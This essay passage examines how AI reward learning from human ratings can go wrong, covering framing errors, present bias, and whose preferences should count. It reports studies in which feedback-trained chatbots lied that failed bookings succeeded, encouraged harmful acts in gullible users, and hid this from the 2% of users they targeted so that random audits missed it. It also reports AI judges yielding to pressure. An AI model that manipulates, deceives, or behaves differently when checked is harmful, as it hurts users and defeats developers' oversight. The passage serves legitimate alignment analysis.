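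The calculations so far assume that people's preferences stay the same while the system learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when the system can change them. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings is 100 points down after the first theory, breaks even after the second and is ahead from the third onwards. It gains by changing Bob's preferences, even if nobody intends this, because the sum includes his later ratings regardless of how he came to give them.

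A system that considers only its next action would leave Bob alone, because it would never recover the first 100 points. But it would also have no reason to avoid clickbait, which earns a high rating now but makes people distrust later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Their argument also complicates the case for delayed ratings, because a delay gives the system more time to influence the person who will rate it. The incentive to influence people's answers comes from rewarding a system for answers that its earlier actions can change, not from asking often. Frequent ratings do, however, give developers a steady supply of such answers.

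In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the therapy chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

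Other AI models played the users, and the background descriptions of these users included hints about which ones were gullible or dependent. Real users might reveal less, or complain sooner. Most of the learned behaviour also involved deceiving people or giving them what they already wanted, rather than changing their preferences. The closest case to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated its later messages more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up doesn't realistically describe most people.

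The safeguards tested worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another AI remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes left a subtler form of manipulation.

Later work extends the concern to assistants that learn each user's tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. A company could then cite users' sincere approval as evidence that the system serves them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. To apply such a limit,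 a company would need to estimate that baseline, which it could do by giving a random group of users a different version of the system.

### Spending two minutes of a person's attention

Ratings cost people time, so a designer has to choose between many quick answers and a few careful ones. Suppose a user is willing to spend two minutes a month. That is enough for 30 taps of four seconds each, on 30 separate occasions, or two considered answers of a minute each on separate days. Invented values on a 100-point scale show how the choice depends on the errors:

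| | Taps | Considered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 30 | 2 |
| Framing shift | 8 | 4 |
| Immediacy shift | 6 | 0 |
| Passing state | 10 | 10 |
| Slip | 30 | 10 |

The immediacy shift is what the pleasure of the moment adds to the rating. The two constant shifts add up before squaring, so by the earlier measurement model

taps: (8 + 6)² + 10²/30 + 30²/30 = 229, a typical error of 15.1

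considered answers: 4² + 10²/2 + 10²/2 = 116, a typical error of 10.8

The considered answers are more accurate even though there are only two of them. With the other values unchanged, the taps would be more accurate only if their immediacy shift were below about 1.1 points. With no shift, their typical error would be 9.9. The number of taps matters much less than whether the person makes each one just after something pleasant.

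More time favours the considered answers, because taps soon reach the limit set by their constant errors:

| Attention | Taps | Taps without immediacy shift | Considered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.2 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| 2 minutes | 15.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 10 minutes | 14.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

A company with many users could collect taps from everyone and considered answers from a random sample, then use the sample to estimate how much higher taps are than considered answers. If the difference were the same for everyone and the company estimated it exactly, correcting 30 taps for it would leave only the framing shift of 4, and the typical error would fall to 7.0. In practice the difference will vary, so the company would need separate corrections for different kinds of reply, such as flattering and blunt ones.

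One large project also shows that volume alone can't be relied on to make up for poor labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unselected comparisons to a starting set hardly improved a reward model, while adding carefully selected ones improved it steadily. Human labels took between ten seconds and five minutes each and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The selected and unselected comparisons differed in more than the time people spent on them, so the result doesn't show that slow answers are better.

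### What the remedies can fix

Developers can find out how noisy a set of labels is by repeating only a few items. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labellers whose standards drift. Repeating items is a less efficient way to improve the data than labelling new ones. In three collections of conversations labelled for emotion, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that a first additional vote on an item improved predictions about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as a second one. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons. Developers therefore have good reason to repeat a small share of items as a check and use the rest of their labelling budget on new ones.

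Rotating the wording of a question can reveal a constant framing shift that repeating the same item would miss. It can also reduce the shift. If four fair wordings shift ratings by 8, 6, 2 and −4 points, using them equally shifts the average rating by only 3. Rotation takes users no extra time, though ratings become harder to compare from month to month if the mix of wordings changes. It also fails when every wording has the same fault, as when four versions of "Was this good?" are all asked just after a reply and so catch the user in the same mood.

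A "no preference" option keeps people from inventing a difference. The same opinions can produce quite different rewards depending on whether that option is offered and how its answers are counted. Suppose 45 people out of 100 prefer reply A, 15 prefer B and 40 don't mind. Counting each "don't mind" as half a vote for each reply gives A 65% and a reward gap of 0.62. Discarding those answers gives A 75% and a gap of 1.10. If everyone had to choose, and 30 of the undecided picked B because it was on the left while the other 10 picked A, A would get 55% and the gap would be 0.20.

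Technical results support letting labellers mark pairs as tied. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, explains that the ordinary Bradley-Terry method often gives tied pairs sizeable differences in score, while a version that allows for ties keeps those differences near zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits, but it had no human-labelled data with ties to test. Tired labellers might choose a tie to avoid thinking, so a developer should check whether ties become more common late in a session.

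Resting people between bursts of questions should limit fatigue. The year-long watch study spaced out its phone surveys in this way, but it had no comparison group without rests. Bursts also make the results less precise, because answers from one sitting reflect the same mood. Collecting the 30 taps in three sittings instead of on 30 occasions would raise their typical error from 9.9 to 11.3, even without an immediacy shift. Another option is to ask only when something has probably changed. *PREFAB* (2026) tested this with 25 people labelling their own emotions and found that it reduced their workload while preserving the quality of the labels. An assistant could likewise skip the question after a tenth routine reply and ask it after changing its advice.

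Asking people again after the outcome has the most direct experimental support, which comes from the experiment with an imaginary shop where customers learned whether their purchase met their needs. But this method is slow, and the answers depend partly on luck and memory.

Developers can also correct for errors after collecting the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that assumes people choose the wrong reply at a known rate ε. The same idea applied to a simple share of votes gives

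corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With a slip rate ε of 10%, the method corrects an observed 68.5% to 73.1%, which recovers the original gap of 1. The method fails as ε approaches 50%, because the labels become random and the denominator approaches zero. It also requires knowing ε. Assuming 20% when the true rate is 10% would give a gap of 1.44 instead of 1.

Correcting for noise can increase the sway caused by a question's wording. If wording has turned an even choice into an observed 60–40 split, the formula with ε at 10% treats the split as a real preference weakened by random errors and raises the 60% to 62.5%. The unwanted gap grows from 0.41 to 0.51 in log-odds. Developers should therefore look for one-sided errors before they correct for random ones.

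Other methods try to allow for present bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for the possibility that someone gave in to temptation. In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A simpler model inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, but the paper's model gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because one route looked like a failed attempt to get there. In a related experiment, people also rated temptation as the best explanation for such a detour.

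Behaviour alone often can't reveal what someone prefers. Someone who takes chocolate worth 6 over an apple may value the apple at 10 and have a β of 0.5, or value it at 5 and have no present bias. Watching them make the same choice every day won't show which is true, but asking them a week ahead will, because they would choose the apple only if they valued it at 10. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that when people don't discount the future at a constant rate, observing what they do generally reveals too little about their preferences to determine the best course of action. A system that learns only from clicks and taps can't solve this problem by collecting more of them.

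### Whether the problem may solve itself

Many developers would argue that individual errors don't matter because they collect labels from so many people, which assumes that the labels are right on average even if each one is far off. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) base their method in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* on this "wisdom of the crowd". They cite a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds when the ox weighed 1,198. The assumption is plausible when one reply is clearly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues agree is the case in many labelling tasks. It is less plausible when everyone answers on the same screen at the same moment. If the organisers had first asked every visitor whether the ox weighed more than 2,000 pounds, the average might have been much too high.

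A more sophisticated reply is that reward models can represent hesitation instead of treating every choice as certain. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a model that uses all the grades labellers give, from "significantly better" to "about equal", and learns from the data how large a gap each grade represents. The model predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time and matched or outperformed earlier methods that set these gaps by hand. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference.

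This addresses much of the worry about noise and some of the worry about constructed preferences, but it does not remove sway. If people choose A 75% of the time because it usually appears on the left, a model that reproduces the 75% has learned the effect of the layout. Better statistical methods can correct this only if the developer varied the layout and recorded it.

The strongest case for relying less on ratings comes from tasks that a computer can check. A developer can reward a model when its code passes the tests or a proof checker accepts its proof, and the result doesn't depend on a user's mood. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in such a reward is a mistake in the specification, which developers can in principle find and fix. But a program that passes its tests may still not do what the user had in mind, and developers can't use a test to settle how blunt an assistant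 should be about Ana's email.

AI judges could replace people on such questions, but they have similar weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu described a choice correctly and added that the other reply was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Stronger models released since then may resist better. Developers would still need to test AI judges with varied wordings, as they should with people.

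### Who decides which answer counts

Suppose a developer removes every slip and framing effect and finds that Ana still likes praise when she reads it and regrets it a week later. No further measurement can determine which of these answers an assistant should follow. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with a gym membership. Joining costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + t) as much, the plan looks worthwhile from home:

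−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

At the gym, the same person values the workout at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home at 0, so they leave. Both judgments are honest, but they imply different answers about whether a helpful assistant should encourage the workout.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts when preferences change, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
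|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person can pay |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | They may be unable to change their mind later |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | Little may be left for the system to do |
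| The person now, ignoring the future | Rewards things like clickbait |
| One version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | The only permitted action may be to do nothing |

Developers now mostly make this decision when they design the rating form. A thumb icon beneath each reply gives the most weight to a person's judgment at that moment, while a survey a week later gives the most weight to their judgment after they have seen the consequences. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser with a duty to its client might help correct inconsistencies over time. That seems right when a client asks for such help, but a company could also use it to justify overriding people who simply enjoy something the company considers unwise.

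Users could make more of the decision themselves. An assistant could show Ana her two ratings side by side and ask which one should guide its replies to her next draft. Kahneman's theatre-ticket problem suggested that people can resolve some conflicts of this kind. The assistant should word the question neutrally, ask it when she isn't angry, and let her change her answer later. Even then, a rule she sets today could bind her in circumstances she didn't foresee. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then asks it to order some. The assistant could remind her of the rule and wait a few minutes before acting, which would give her earlier wish some weight without making it final.
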